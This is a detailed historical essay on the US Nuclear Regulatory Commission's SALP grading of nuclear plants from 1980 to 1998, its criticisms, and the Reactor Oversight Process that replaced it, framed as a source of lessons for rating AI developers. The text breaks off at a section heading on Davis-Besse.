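# The US Nuclear Plant Rating Program SALP and Its Lessons for Rating AI Developers

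## How the NRC graded nuclear plants

The Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) was a program in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, graded the companies that ran them. From 1980 until the late 1990s, a board of NRC officials reviewed each plant's record every year or two and voted a grade of 1, 2 or 3 for each main part of its work. The grades were public. In April 2000 the NRC started a different system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which relies on numerical thresholds and set responses. Outside groups now grade AI developers on safety in roughly the way the SALP boards graded nuclear companies, by having people with relevant experience read different kinds of evidence and decide on a grade.

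The licensee, not the NRC, is responsible for running a plant safely. NRC inspectors check samples of the licensee's work against the rules. Until the late 1970s, most inspectors worked from regional offices and visited the plants. The NRC had only just begun to station resident inspectors at plants full time when Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down on March 28, 1979. It was the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power, although its small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health, according to The Black Vault, a document archive. The NRC then hired heavily and had residents at every site by the early 1980s, as its operations chief, James Taylor, recalled in the NRC's *Briefing on Inspection Criteria, Evolution of Assessment, and SALP System* (1996), the transcript of a staff briefing to the agency's five commissioners.

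### The letters before SALP

Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, correctly reports that Three Mile Island got B's under an earlier NRC grading system, but most of the post's other details about that system do not match the memo it reproduces. Lochbaum writes that the NRC gave reactors report cards twice a year, with A for exceptional and C for acceptable, and that Three Mile Island got its B's shortly before its meltdown.

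That memo dates from September 1977 and appears in the NRC's *Licensee Regulatory Performance Evaluation* (1979), a collection of internal papers. In the memo, E. Morris Howard, who ran one of the regional offices, tried out a statistical formula on data from 1976. The NRC had not adopted the formula. In October 1978 the inspection office was still asking the commissioners to approve a trial program, and the office had published none of its results.

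Howard's team counted two things at each reactor: findings that the licensee had broken NRC rules, and reports of events that traced back to errors by staff or in procedures. Since more inspection turns up more violations, the team adjusted for inspection time. In a first draft, which covered the first half of 1976, one common reactor type averaged about 1.1 infractions (the middle of three grades of violation) per 100 hours of inspection. A plant that got 500 hours therefore had an expected count of 5.5. Its score was the gap between the expected and the actual count, divided by the square root of the expected count:

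Z = (expected − actual) / √expected

With 8 infractions, such a plant would score (5.5 − 8) / √5.5, or about −1.1. The team then combined the violation and event scores, giving violations three times the weight of events. A total above 1 was above average, a total below −1 was below average, and anything between was average. The September memo uses letters instead of these labels, and its scores fit the same cut-offs.

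So a B meant "close to the average for similar reactors in 1976". Three Mile Island's total was −0.2 in a simplified version of the formula and −0.4 in the detailed one. The first draft also lists the plant as "Three Mile Island 1", but the reactor that melted was Unit 2. This weakens the anecdote, though it still has some relevance because the formula aimed to measure management and the same company ran both units. The first draft's component scores are more instructive. The plant scored −2.2 on events caused by staff and procedures, well below average, and was average overall only because the formula gave violations much more weight. Equal weights would have put it in the bottom group.

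Some of the staff also argued that a count of violations might reveal little about safety, and that differences between inspectors could hide differences between plants. The inspection office had also surveyed inspectors and managers, who rated the sites they knew, but their ratings of a single site often varied a good deal. The survey results did not fully match the formula's results either. In the same NRC papers, the office proposed a two-year trial that would combine numbers with judgment. The staff designed the trial, but the accident interrupted it.

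### SALP begins

The replacement came in February 1980. *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Stello, 1980) presented it to the commissioners as part of the response to Three Mile Island. Victor Stello, the head of the inspection office, gave the program five aims: to identify unacceptable performance, improve licensee performance, improve the inspection program, help managers decide where to spend resources, and make the regional offices consistent. By 1996 the staff said the purposes that had stayed constant were to direct inspection effort and to tell licensees and the public what the NRC thought of a plant.

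Under Stello's design, a board of people who dealt with the plant, including the resident inspector, would read and weigh the violations and event reports instead of using the formula. The design explicitly ruled out a statistical analysis of the violations. For each functional area (a part of the plant's work, such as operations or maintenance), the board would choose "increase", "decrease" or "no change" in inspection, so the original mark was an instruction to the NRC about its own inspectors. In September 1981, after the first round, the commissioners similarly wanted three categories defined by how much attention a plant needed, because they thought this would avoid the harm of ranking utilities.

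SALP ratings soon mattered outside the NRC. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's audit, *OIG Review of NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance Program (SALP)* (1989), found that SALP reports affected licensees' financial ratings, their press coverage and, to varying extents, the rates that state commissions let them charge.

### One grade from start to finish

By 1996 the procedure had settled into a fixed sequence that began with inspection. Inspectors had to complete each of the 18 procedures in the NRC's core program at least once per assessment period, so that the board would have evidence in every area. Resident inspectors did most of this work. The core program took up about 60 percent of inspection effort, and nearly all the rest went to whatever the regional office thought needed a closer look.

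Some weeks before the board met, staff summarized the inspection record for each of the four functional areas: operations, maintenance, engineering, and "plant support", which covered radiation protection, emergency planning, security, fire protection and housekeeping. A resident inspector might write one summary and a regional specialist another. Board members also read the inspection record themselves, and had to have visited the site recently.

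The SALP board consisted of three senior managers, two from the regional office and one from headquarters. They met for most of a day, with residents and other staff in the room to answer questions, and voted on each area in turn. They had these definitions to work from, here in paraphrase from the NRC slides:

- Category 1, superior: the licensee's controls work, it spots new problems itself, and it gets to the root of them, so that they do not come back.
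- Category 2, good: the same things are normally true, but there may be deficiencies. Some problems escape notice and some fixes are incomplete.
- Category 3, acceptable: one or more weaknesses may be present. Controls may be inadequate in important areas, the licensee may examine itself only once a problem is apparent, it may not clearly grasp what a significant issue means for safety, or its analysis of causes may stop too soon. The margin to unacceptable performance is small in important respects.

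Much of the difference between a 1 and a 2 is in the words "normally" and "usually". The line between a 2 and a 3 is even harder to find. Suppose, for example, that two valves of the same make fail routine tests at a plant during an assessment period. The maintenance crew repairs each within days. After the second failure, the crew traces the fault to a wrong lubricant, but it checks the other valves of that make only when the resident inspector asks, and then finds one more with the same fault. The rest of the maintenance record is clean.

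The definitions could support either a 2 or a 3. One board member could give a 2 because the repairs worked, the crew found the cause, and the definition allows for some incomplete fixes. Another could give a 3 because the licensee looked for a wider problem only after one was obvious. Taylor used a similar example in 1996 to explain the Category 3 wording: a licensee deals with one failed valve and does not ask whether it should test others. The dates could matter too, since under the rules from 1993 on, boards had to emphasize the last six months of the period.

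William Borchardt, who ran the inspection program branch, told the commissioners that split votes like this, with two members choosing one score and the third another, were "not all that uncommon." The members would then discuss how much weight each had given a particular event, and the third usually came to agree with the other two. If not, they sent a two-to-one vote to the regional administrator, who headed the regional office. The administrator made the final decision and documented the disagreement.

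The NRC's *Implementing the Revised Systematic Assessment of Licencee Performance (SALP) Program* (1993) called for a report of about two pages per functional area, issued about 45 days after the assessment period ended. A public meeting took place within 60 days, usually at or near the plant, and the licensee could use it to add information or dispute the grade.

In the valve case, the choice between a 2 and a 3 would have had practical consequences. If a plant got a 3 in any area, the NRC asked the licensee to state in writing what it would do about it, and both were to give the area more attention. A 2 left inspection at about its normal level, and a 1 usually reduced it to the core program. The next assessment came after 24 months if the plant's overall performance was superior, and after 12 months or more otherwise.

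### How the scale and the board changed

None of this was stable for long. The table condenses the history that the NRC staff attached to the 1996 briefing.

| Year | Labels, best to worst | Functional areas | Assessment period | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Above average, average, below average | 18 | Up to 2 years | Varied; headquarters led |
| 1982 | High, satisfactory, minimally satisfactory | 9 | 12 months | Varied; regions led |
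| 1984 | Same | 10 | 18 months; 12 for problem performers | Varied; regional and headquarters members |
| 1985 | Same | 11 | Same | Same |
| 1988 | Substantially exceeds, is above, or meets minimal regulatory requirements | 7 | 15 months; range 12 to 18 | 2 senior managers and 4 to 7 others |
| 1990 | Superior, good, acceptable | 7 | Same | Same |
| 1993 | Same | 4 | 18 months; 24 optional for superior performers | 4 senior managers |
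| 1995 | Same | 4 | 18 months; 24 required for superior performers | Same |
| 1996 | Same | 4 | 12 to 24 months; 24 for superior performers | 3 senior managers |

The drop from 18 areas to 9 partly reflects a change in how areas were counted, because the first list mixed areas of work with general attributes. The changes to the rating labels matter more. The first labels rated plants relative to one another, the 1988 labels relative to the regulations, and the 1990 labels relative to a notion of safety performance that the regulations did not define. A plant that received a 3 in both 1989 and 1991 was therefore rated against two different standards. The NRC also softened the bottom label from "minimally satisfactory" to "acceptable". When a commissioner asked why, Borchardt said the NRC had expected the public to understand the new word better.

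From 1984, a board could add "improving" or "declining" to a grade. The NRC dropped these labels in 1993, although a report could still discuss a clear trend in its text. With only three grades, this removed useful information. Commissioner Kenneth Rogers pointed out in 1996 that a plant would get the same grade whether it was steady in the middle of Category 3, near the bottom and improving, or in the middle and declining.

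The 1993 revision also limited voting to senior managers, which removed the resident inspectors from the board. In a 1989–1990 NRC survey, licensees had complained of being captive to their resident, who could sway an important grade. Frank Miraglia, head of the NRC's reactor office, told the commissioners that there had perhaps been undue influence "one way or another", and that the agency wanted more consistency between regions. These were reasonable grounds for the change, but the resident knew more than anyone else at the NRC about the plant's daily operation, and after 1993 the voting managers received that knowledge only through summaries and discussion.

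### From SALP to the Watch List

SALP grades were slow by design, since each covered a year or more. The NRC had a second forum for the plants that worried it most. *Integrated Review of the NRC Assessment Process for Operating Commercial Nuclear Reactors* (Callan 1997) traces this forum to a 1985 accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which lost its feedwater, the supply that carries heat away from the reactor. From April 1986, the agency's senior managers, including the regional administrators, met twice a year to discuss problem plants, and these meetings produced the Watch List.

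The briefing papers for each plant discussed at the senior managers' meetings included its latest SALP results and its SALP history, along with recent operating experience, performance data and an account of what the licensee and the NRC were doing about known problems. By 1996, regional staff were reviewing every plant every six months, using the SALP functional areas, and the plants for the senior managers to discuss were then chosen at screening meetings.

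No particular grade put a plant on the list. Miraglia described a 3 as one input. The licensee had already been warned, and the senior managers wanted to know whether it was acting on the warning. They also looked at events since the last SALP report, such as equipment failures and operator errors. If they could not tell how a plant was doing, they could send in a special team to find out, which the NRC had done about 14 times by the end of 1996. If a plant was slipping but not yet bad enough for the list, they could send a "trending letter", which Miraglia called a warning shot.

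The Watch List had its own numbered categories, which were easy to confuse with SALP's. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, Category 1 was for plants coming off the list, Category 2 for plants that could run under close watch, and Category 3 for plants that were shut down and needed the NRC's permission to restart. In SALP, by contrast, a 3 meant acceptable performance. From 1990, the NRC suspended SALP grading for plants in Watch List Category 3.

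Plants on the list faced bad publicity, much more inspection and possibly financial damage, and they had to make sustained, expensive improvements to get off it. Being listed was not always enough alone to make a plant improve. The staff recalled that Turkey Point, in Florida, was on the list for three or four years. Taylor credited its turnaround to a meeting between NRC officials and the parent company's board of directors, and believed the plant was almost a SALP 1 performer by 1996. Dresden, in Illinois, spent nearly eight of SALP's last ten years on the list, by Lochbaum's count.

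## Why the grades were criticized

SALP had critics inside the NRC, among the licensees and in Congress. Licensees mostly objected to how the NRC set its grades and how outsiders used them. Congress's auditors thought the NRC did too little about plants it already knew were in trouble.

### Regional differences

The NRC Office of the Inspector General studied three of the five regional offices between September 1987 and October 1988. Its auditors sat in on SALP board meetings, interviewed NRC officials and the managers of three utilities, and compared five recent reports from each region.

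The evidence available to the boards varied by region. Region I, in the Northeast, published the hours its inspectors had spent on each functional area. Region II, in the Southeast, showed the hours to its boards but left them out of the reports, because a utility might dispute them or mistake a heavily inspected area for an important one. Region III, in the Midwest, had just begun to collect them. Headquarters was supposed to keep the regions consistent, but it had budgeted only half of one person's time for SALP. Two coordinators left during 1988, and the job was vacant in October.

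The auditors did not test whether two boards given the same record would vote for the same grade, so most of their findings concern uneven procedure, which may or may not have produced uneven grades. Results clearly differed, however, for plants that had shut down. Region I kept grading them as usual. Region III noted that an assessment period had passed and left every grade blank. In Region II, the Tennessee Valley Authority's plants received no SALP assessments after they closed in 1985.

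Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, was the most awkward case. The NRC ordered it to shut down in March 1987 after finding control room staff asleep, and the SALP board then judged its operations, quality assurance and training unacceptable. The scale had no grade for that, so the NRC entered an "N", for "no rating", in those areas of its summary table. In the table for October 1987, 17 of Region I's 23 entries have a 2 for operations, five have a 1, none has a 3, and Peach Bottom has an N. Because an N could also mean that inspectors had seen too little to judge, or that the plant had done no work of that kind, readers could not have identified the region's worst operator from the table alone.

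Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, had the opposite problem. It had been shut since April 1986, and in late June 1988 the NRC's senior managers kept it in Watch List Category 3, for closed plants with significant weaknesses. A week later its SALP board gave it nine 2s, a 1 for engineering and technical support, and a 3 with an improving trend for radiological controls. Surveillance testing, fire protection, security and quality assurance had risen from a 3 to a 2. Operations also got a 2, although the reactor had not run during the 15 months under review. The licensee may have earned those grades by repairing its programs, but the grades implied normal inspection at a plant the senior managers wanted to watch closely. The regional administrator told the auditors that the two programs were unrelated and so did not conflict. The *Cape Cod Times* reported that Pilgrim's grades had gone up and that it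 was still among the 16 worst plants.

In his April 1989 reply, Victor Stello, by then the agency's operations chief, agreed that the NRC needed a policy on grading problem plants but rejected a fixed report format because the regions needed flexibility. He also said that senior managers had already considered an "unacceptable" grade and decided against it. In 1990 the NRC stopped grading Category 3 Watch List plants, which ended contradictions like Pilgrim's but left the plants in the worst condition without SALP grades.

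### What a 3 meant

The auditors had wanted a failing grade only for plants that had already closed because of poor performance. The commissioners voted in 1990 against having one at all. At the NRC's 1996 briefing, Borchardt said they had rejected it because the agency would respond to unacceptable performance immediately, with a shutdown order if necessary, and a failing grade months later would add nothing.

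That reasoning works only if the NRC acted immediately. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reports that the NRC had by then ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom. Licensees usually closed troubled plants themselves, often after the NRC had become heavily involved. Until they did, a grade of 3 could mean anything from moderately weak performance to being close to a shutdown.

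Commissioner Nils Diaz, who had read about ten of the reports before the 1996 briefing, criticized their wording. He complained that terms such as "weakness" and "lack of sensitivity" did not identify a problem. Some reports, he said, gave a broken pump the same prominence as an operator who left the control room for five minutes while two other licensed operators were there. He also objected to the definition of Category 3, which began with the licensee's "attention and involvement", because a licensee could give a pump a great deal of attention and do nothing about it. Borchardt answered that the NRC would treat such inaction as unacceptable, but this did not resolve the problem with the definition. Miraglia accepted that the definition might need rewriting.

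Taylor's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1996), which has the same title as Stello's original proposal, gives the results for fiscal 1995, when the NRC issued 44 reports. Seven sites got a 1 in all four functional areas, and six got at least one 3. If each report covered one site, the other 31, or about 70 percent, got a mix of 1s and 2s. These grades were enough to direct inspectors, which was SALP's original purpose, but they were much less useful for spotting a plant in the large middle group whose performance had started to decline.

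The NRC also found that SALP grades generally agreed with its performance indicators, such as the number of safety system failures at each plant. This agreement is weaker support for the grades than it seems because, according to GAO, the task force that chose the indicators in 1986 had made correlation with SALP one of its criteria.

### The resident inspector's vote

Licensees' fear of being captive to their resident inspector helped bring about the 1993 rule that only senior managers could vote. Miraglia recalled that the consultants Towers Perrin, who had surveyed licensees, raised the issue again in a report in 1991–1992. The NRC's historian dates that report to 1994, which would be too late to have influenced the rule. Borchardt defended the rule in 1996, arguing that a report based almost entirely on one inspector's view would not make the rest of the agency think about the plant.

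The rule probably made less difference than either side expected. Before 1993 a board typically had about seven members, so the resident's single vote could rarely decide a grade. Residents had influence mainly because they drafted much of the report, and they continued to brief the board after 1993. They mainly lost the ability to record disagreement with the managers as a vote.

There is little evidence on whether the grades became more consistent. By the end of 1995, observers were attending and critiquing about half of the board meetings to keep practice uniform. But when the NRC asked licensees that year whether documented facts supported the reports' conclusions, six said yes and six said no.

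An incident at the Millstone plant in Connecticut shows that managers further from a plant can overrule a resident inspector who has judged the danger better. Between May and August 1993, as the new SALP rule was taking effect, workers at Millstone's Unit 2 made about 30 attempts to repair a leaking valve without shutting down the reactor. The senior resident inspector recommended a shutdown, but regional managers refused because they saw no basis for one in the regulations. The repairs eventually damaged the valve so badly that the reactor had to shut down anyway, and the NRC later called the episode "egregious". The NRC's former operations chief told GAO that he would have ordered an immediate shutdown had he known. This is only one case, and the dispute was over enforcement rather than a SALP grade.

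### Investors, state regulators and the press

The Inspector General's auditors thought that SALP affected licensees' finances, but none of their examples is a documented case of a grade changing an electricity rate or share price. A utility representative told them that a former commissioner had written a book ranking every nuclear plant, partly by SALP grade, and that the book was heavily used in financial ratings. A trade publication had compared plants' average grades with their operating costs. At least one state utility commission had considered using SALP in an incentive plan for its utilities. Florida Power told the NRC in 1995 that scores had been economically "punitive", but Taylor's summary of its response contains no figures.

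That response was part of a consultation on the 1993 changes. The NRC sent its questions to licensees, states and public interest groups in August 1995 and received 22 responses. Licensees wrote 21 of them, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the other. The 21 licensees ran 65 reactors, well over half of the country's total. No state, public interest group or member of the public replied.

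About two-thirds of the respondents thought the 1993 changes had improved SALP, and none thought they had made it worse. But more than half brought up the numerical scores, which the NRC had not asked about, and 11 wanted to abolish them. Public Service Electric and Gas wrote that people read 1, 2 and 3 as "Good/Fair/Fail", and that investors, state regulators and the press used the scores inappropriately. The company had its own reasons to care, since it owned the Salem plant in New Jersey, which had received its lowest SALP grades in January 1995 and closed by June.

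All 14 licensees that answered a question about public understanding said the changes had not improved it. They may well have been right, since hardly anyone came to the public meetings. But the licensees were describing what other people thought, and the NRC had no replies from the public to compare with theirs.

Some licensees were more worried about the power the grades gave NRC staff. Southern California Edison argued that because a 1 depended on opinion, officials who could grant or withhold it could influence a company's employees much as its own managers did. Southern Nuclear said the staff used SALP to press for things the regulations did not require. This complaint is related to the one about outside use, because the more a bad grade hurt a company, the harder it was for the company to ignore an inspector's preferences.

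The NRC kept the scores. Taylor noted that licensees had been making the same objection for more than seven years, and that the commissioners had decided each time that the benefits of numbers outweighed the side effects. Pennsylvania Power & Light had proposed a smaller change, keeping the three levels but reporting them only as "superior", "good" and "acceptable", without the numbers. This would have made it harder to read a 3 as a fail.

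### Warnings that came too late

GAO examined three plants, Salem, Millstone and Cooper, because two senators were concerned that some plants had declined badly under the NRC's supervision. These cases can show how oversight failed, but not how often it failed. The table lists each plant's SALP record and the date the plant closed.

| Plant | SALP record | Senior managers first discussed it | Shutdown | Watch List |
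|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem 1 and 2, New Jersey | First fell in 1993; lowest grades announced January 1995 | January 1990 | May and June 1995 | January 1997 |
| Millstone 2, Connecticut | Generally worsened from 1989; "significant weaknesses" in operations and maintenance in 1994 | June 1991 | February 1996 | January 1996 |
| Cooper, Nebraska | Worsened in 1993 | June 1993 | 1994 | Never |

The SALP boards lowered the grades before all three shutdowns, but they were slow to do so at Salem. Inspectors described the plant's poor physical condition in 1989, senior managers discussed it in 1990, and special inspection teams visited in 1991 and 1992, but its grades did not fall until 1993. The NRC also increased its inspection hours as the grades fell, so some of the drop may reflect closer inspection of old problems rather than new decline.

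The boards could not grade other problems because nobody had inspected for them. These problems concerned the plants' design basis, meaning the functions and limits to which their structures and systems were designed and approved. Cooper had fallen short for 20 years on a system for preventing leaks of radioactivity. Millstone 2 had conditions outside its design basis, one dating to 1975, and the NRC learned of some only when the licensee reported them. In August 1986, Millstone's Units 1 and 2 had received a 1 in seven of the ten areas graded, including operations and quality programs. Those grades may have been a fair summary of what inspectors had looked at.

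Taylor told the commissioners in 1996 that resident inspectors were not trained in design, and that the NRC had made a mistake by shifting so much attention to daily operations. He also said that the SALP engineering grade mostly covered how well engineers supported operations. A plant could therefore get a good engineering grade without anyone checking whether it still matched its approved design. Better voting or clearer definitions would not have fixed this. After Millstone, the NRC started new design inspections and required licensees to certify that their plants conformed to their design basis.

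The NRC's failure to act on known problems was the most damaging of the faults at Salem. The NRC required the plant's owner to resolve 43 technical issues before restarting it. The NRC had known about 38 of them before the shutdown, and two had lasted six or seven years. It would have learned little about these issues by giving Salem a 3 earlier.

GAO concluded that the NRC had tolerated such problems because it trusted the plants' backup safety systems and believed licensees when they promised to improve. Cooper restarted after its 1994 shutdown partly because of such promises, and the NRC later found in an audit that the licensee had not corrected many of the problems. Fines did little to change the licensees' behavior. The NRC fined Millstone $237,500 for the valve episode, which was less than the NRC's estimate of what a closed plant cost its owner each day, at least $249,000.

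In 1996, Miraglia was asked why the NRC had not cracked down on Millstone sooner. He said the agency had known about the problems and warned the company's board, but had perhaps put too much faith in the company's improvement programs. Taylor said the staff had separate warnings but had not been "stitching them together". In its response to GAO, the NRC generally agreed with the recommendations but maintained that the deficiencies had never been serious enough to justify ordering a running plant to close.

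### Different remedies, and the case for judgment

Even critics who agreed that SALP was slow drew opposite conclusions. Yankee Atomic, a licensee, complained that licensees had often resolved an issue before it appeared in the SALP report, and wanted the NRC to reconsider whether the program was needed. GAO had found issues that licensees had left unresolved for years, and wanted the NRC to set deadlines for repairs and penalties for missing them.

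Critics also disagreed about how much the grades should depend on judgment. One group of licensee managers said that a company should be able to predict its grades from its own evidence. GAO wanted every inspection program to assess whether a plant's managers were competent, which would have required much more opinion. The NRC had dropped its management assessment in the early 1990s, and its officials replied that competent management was the licensee's responsibility and that the agency lacked the skills to judge it.

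Commissioner Rogers made the best case for keeping judgment in the system. He said the plants that worried the NRC were losing their safety margin without any single failure serious enough to justify a shutdown. He doubted that any set of numbers would show unambiguously where such a plant stood, and he thought it would be very difficult to write a complete list of what earned a 2 or a 3. But he was willing to drop the phrase about "attention and involvement" and have boards judge the results that inspectors had seen, and Diaz accepted this. They disagreed less than it first appeared, because Rogers wanted people to decide how much a plant's problems mattered, and they could still do that if the NRC stated exactly what was wrong, as Diaz wanted.

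There was some evidence for both positions. An NRC study had found two reactors with similar performance indicators, one on the agency's list of good performers for almost four years and the other on the Watch List. The official who did the study thought that managers at the better plant reported more of their problems. If so, ranking plants by numbers alone would have penalized them for candor. But the consulting firm Arthur Andersen found ten plants that senior managers had never put on the Watch List, even though their indicators resembled those of plants on it. Some of those plants may have deserved to stay off the list, but the indicators at least gave the managers a reason to explain why.

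Some licensees supported SALP. Niagara Mohawk told the NRC in 1995 that the program was very good and that it supported the rating system, and Virginia Electric and Power called the process fair, objective and professional. Companies have reasons to be polite to their regulator, but the bluntness of the other responses suggests that these two were free to complain. Still, what the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, heard at the 1996 briefing led her to ask the staff for more objective assessments that identified declining plants earlier and drew a clearer line between acceptable and unacceptable performance.

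## What replaced the grades, and how well it worked

The first plan to replace SALP never took effect. In 1997 the commissioners approved a joint review of SALP, the senior managers' meetings and the six-monthly plant reviews, hoping to make all of them more objective. According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), the staff proposed in March 1998 to give each inspection finding points for its safety significance, total the points in each area and compare the totals with thresholds. Plants would be rated green, yellow or red. Lochbaum, whom one NRC region had invited to comment, mocked the switch to colors by suggesting "1, 2, Red" for the first year to let the public adjust. In June the commissioners objected to the scoring, the colors and the large role of enforcement.

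The Nuclear Energy Institute had meanwhile written its own plan, which used numerical indicators to show how well a plant prevented accidents. As long as the numbers stayed within set limits, the company would deal with its problems itself. The NRC was also under pressure from Senator Pete Domenici, who oversaw its budget in the Senate and threatened in 1998 to cut it. *Near Death*, a set of slides by NRC historian Wellock, begins its account with Domenici and Chairman Jackson.

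On September 16, 1998, the NRC (1998) announced that it had suspended SALP. At a four-day workshop later that month, NRC staff, companies, states and public interest groups agreed on the principles of a new system, which borrowed heavily from the industry's plan. A trial ran from May 30 to November 27, 1999. Nuclear Engineering International counted nine participating plants with 13 reactors. Salem and Cooper, two of the plants whose decline GAO had studied, took part. In March 2000 the commissioners approved the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) for nationwide use, and it began on April 2.

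### Cornerstones and colors

SALP's functional areas roughly matched the departments of a plant. The ROP divides safety into seven "cornerstones", and the first four follow the course of an accident:

- Initiating events: how often something upsets the plant, such as the loss of outside power.
- Mitigating systems: whether the emergency equipment would work.
- Barrier integrity: whether the fuel cladding, the cooling system and the containment building would hold radioactive material in.
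- Emergency preparedness: whether staff could carry out the emergency plan.

The others cover radiation doses to the public, radiation doses to workers, and security.

The NRC judges each cornerstone on performance indicators, which the licensee reports every quarter, and on inspection findings. Each indicator and finding gets a color: Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing concern. The commissioners had earlier objected to using colors. The NRC meant a Yellow indicator and a Yellow finding to be equally serious, so that it could count them together.

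### One indicator with numbers

A scram is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, which either an automatic system or an operator can trigger. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which licensees use to prepare their reports, gives this formula for unplanned scrams:

Indicator = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) / hours of operation in the last four quarters

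"Operation" here means that the reactor is sustaining a chain reaction. A reactor with 80 percent availability operates for about 7,000 hours a year. The guideline includes data for a sample reactor, whose indicator is calculated as follows.

| Four quarters ending | Scrams | Hours | Indicator | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 3 | 8,592 | 2.4 | Green |
| December 1998 | 5 | 8,568 | 4.1 | White |
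| March 1999 | 6 | 8,183 | 5.1 | White |

The indicator turns White above 3.0, Yellow above 6.0 and Red above 25.0. With the hours in the last row, the reactor would need eight scrams in a year to reach Yellow and 30 to reach Red.

The thresholds are so far apart because they were set in different ways, as the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains. For White, the staff took each plant's worst recent value and set the threshold so that about 95 percent of plants fell on the good side. A plant with a White is therefore unusual, but not necessarily dangerous. For the higher thresholds, analysts used computer models of accident risk at a sample of plants, and raised the scram rate in the models until the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core had risen by 1 in 100,000 per year for Yellow and 1 in 10,000 per year for Red.

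Many indicators have no such link to risk. One tracks how often plant staff correctly perform key tasks, such as notifying the authorities, in emergency drills. The NRC estimated from old inspection reports that the average success rate was 96 percent. It then took the square root of the average as the standard deviation, got 9.7 points, subtracted that to reach about 87 percent, and rounded up to a threshold of 90. The NRC's staff admitted this was not rigorous. The usual formula, applied to the 120 or so tasks the NRC expected a plant to count over two years, gives a standard deviation of less than 2 points, which would have put the threshold at about 94 percent. A panel of experts accepted 90 as a high but workable standard, so this threshold also rests on judgment, although the judgment was made once, in public, for every plant.

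Indicators can also affect the behavior they measure. Some industry representatives worried that counting manual scrams would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tested a substitute for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original.

### Coloring an inspection finding

Inspectors first decide whether a problem is "more than minor". If it is, the NRC estimates, where possible, how much it added to the chance of core damage. Suppose a backup pump would not have worked for the past 37 days, about a tenth of a year, and that, according to a risk model, losing the pump raises the chance of core damage by 2 in 10,000 per year. Averaged over a full year, the increase is 2 in 100,000, which makes the finding Yellow. If the company's analysts then show that operators could probably have started another pump in time, and this cuts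 the estimate by more than half, the finding becomes White.

The company has good reason to make that argument. *Reactor Oversight Process Independent Assessment* (Benner, Collins and colleagues, 2013), a review by six NRC employees who had not helped build the ROP, found that both sides could spend excessive resources on whether a finding was Green or White. SALP boards had argued over the meaning of "normally", while under the ROP the arguments were about the assumptions in a risk model. This was an improvement in one respect, since an engineer can check an assumption about a pump. But the estimates are still uncertain, and a small change in an estimate near a threshold can change a finding's color.

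### The Action Matrix

The colors determine what the NRC does next. The table simplifies the Action Matrix described in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023). The ROP groups the cornerstones into three broad areas: reactor safety, radiation safety and security.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything Green | Baseline inspection only |
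| 2. Regulatory response | One or two Whites in a broad area | Checks the company's analysis of the cause and its repairs |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow, or three Whites in a broad area | Also checks independently how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One Red, several Yellows, or serious problems that spread or persist | Inspects widely, puts the company's commitments in a formal letter, considers orders |
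| 5. Unacceptable performance | A decision by senior managers | Orders the plant to shut down |

A plant stays in columns 2 to 4 until it passes the extra inspection, even if its indicator has returned to Green. This rule addresses GAO's complaint that the NRC had relied on companies' promises to improve. The NRC can depart from the matrix only if its operations chief approves, and the staff must then report the exception to the commissioners.

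Unlike SALP, the matrix also has a failing grade, column 5. The staff looked for objective criteria for assigning it, but gave up and left the decision to senior managers.

Some of the rules that look most mechanical had little technical justification. Until 2016, two Whites in one cornerstone counted as much as a Yellow, and the NRC had no documented technical basis for this. When the staff analyzed the question, they concluded that three Whites were closer to one Yellow, and the commissioners changed the rule. The change also gave companies less reason to contest a second White, an incentive that Benner and colleagues had identified as a cause of the costly disputes.

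### Fewer long shutdowns

Lochbaum counted more than three dozen reactors under SALP that had to shut down for over a year while workers corrected safety problems, an average of nearly two a year. He counted two in total in the ROP's first 16 years. He considered the ROP far better than SALP, but he acknowledged that the numbers could also support the view that SALP was tougher because it kept more bad plants closed.

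The count reflects both the condition of the plants and the behavior of the regulator. Plants on the Watch List usually shut down for one or two years, according to the NRC, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million. Abolishing the list may therefore explain some of the decline in long shutdowns. Lochbaum's two cases also seem to leave out reactors that closed for repairs and never reopened, such as Crystal River 3 in Florida and San Onofre 2 and 3 in California. Even with these three added, the drop would be very large.

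It is harder to say how much of the drop the ROP caused. All the plants switched to it at once, so there is no comparison group that kept SALP. Other changes were also already under way. The Maintenance Rule, which took effect in 1996, requires licensees to monitor how well their maintenance works. Lochbaum himself thought it was the best thing the NRC had done in four decades. Some of the worst plants had also closed permanently by 2000, including Maine Yankee in 1997 and Millstone 1 in 1998, both of which were on the Watch List.

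Safety continued to improve after 2000. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's operations chief, reports that the number of events with a raised risk of core damage fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Since 2020, scrams have occurred at about half the rate of the ROP's first five years. King credits better maintenance, safer equipment and plant modifications, among other things. Thirteen reactors closed over the same period and four started or restarted, but King found essentially the same trends per operating reactor. The smaller fleet therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the closure of worse-than-average reactors might explain some of it.

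There is more direct evidence that the NRC began to act on problems more consistently. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) found that 79 of the 103 operating reactors received more than baseline inspection at some point between 2001 and 2005. Most of the 79 had one or two Whites and got a single follow-up inspection. In SALP's later years, a plant with a small problem of that kind might have kept its rating of 2 and received no further word from the NRC until the next report.

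### The hole at Davis-Besse

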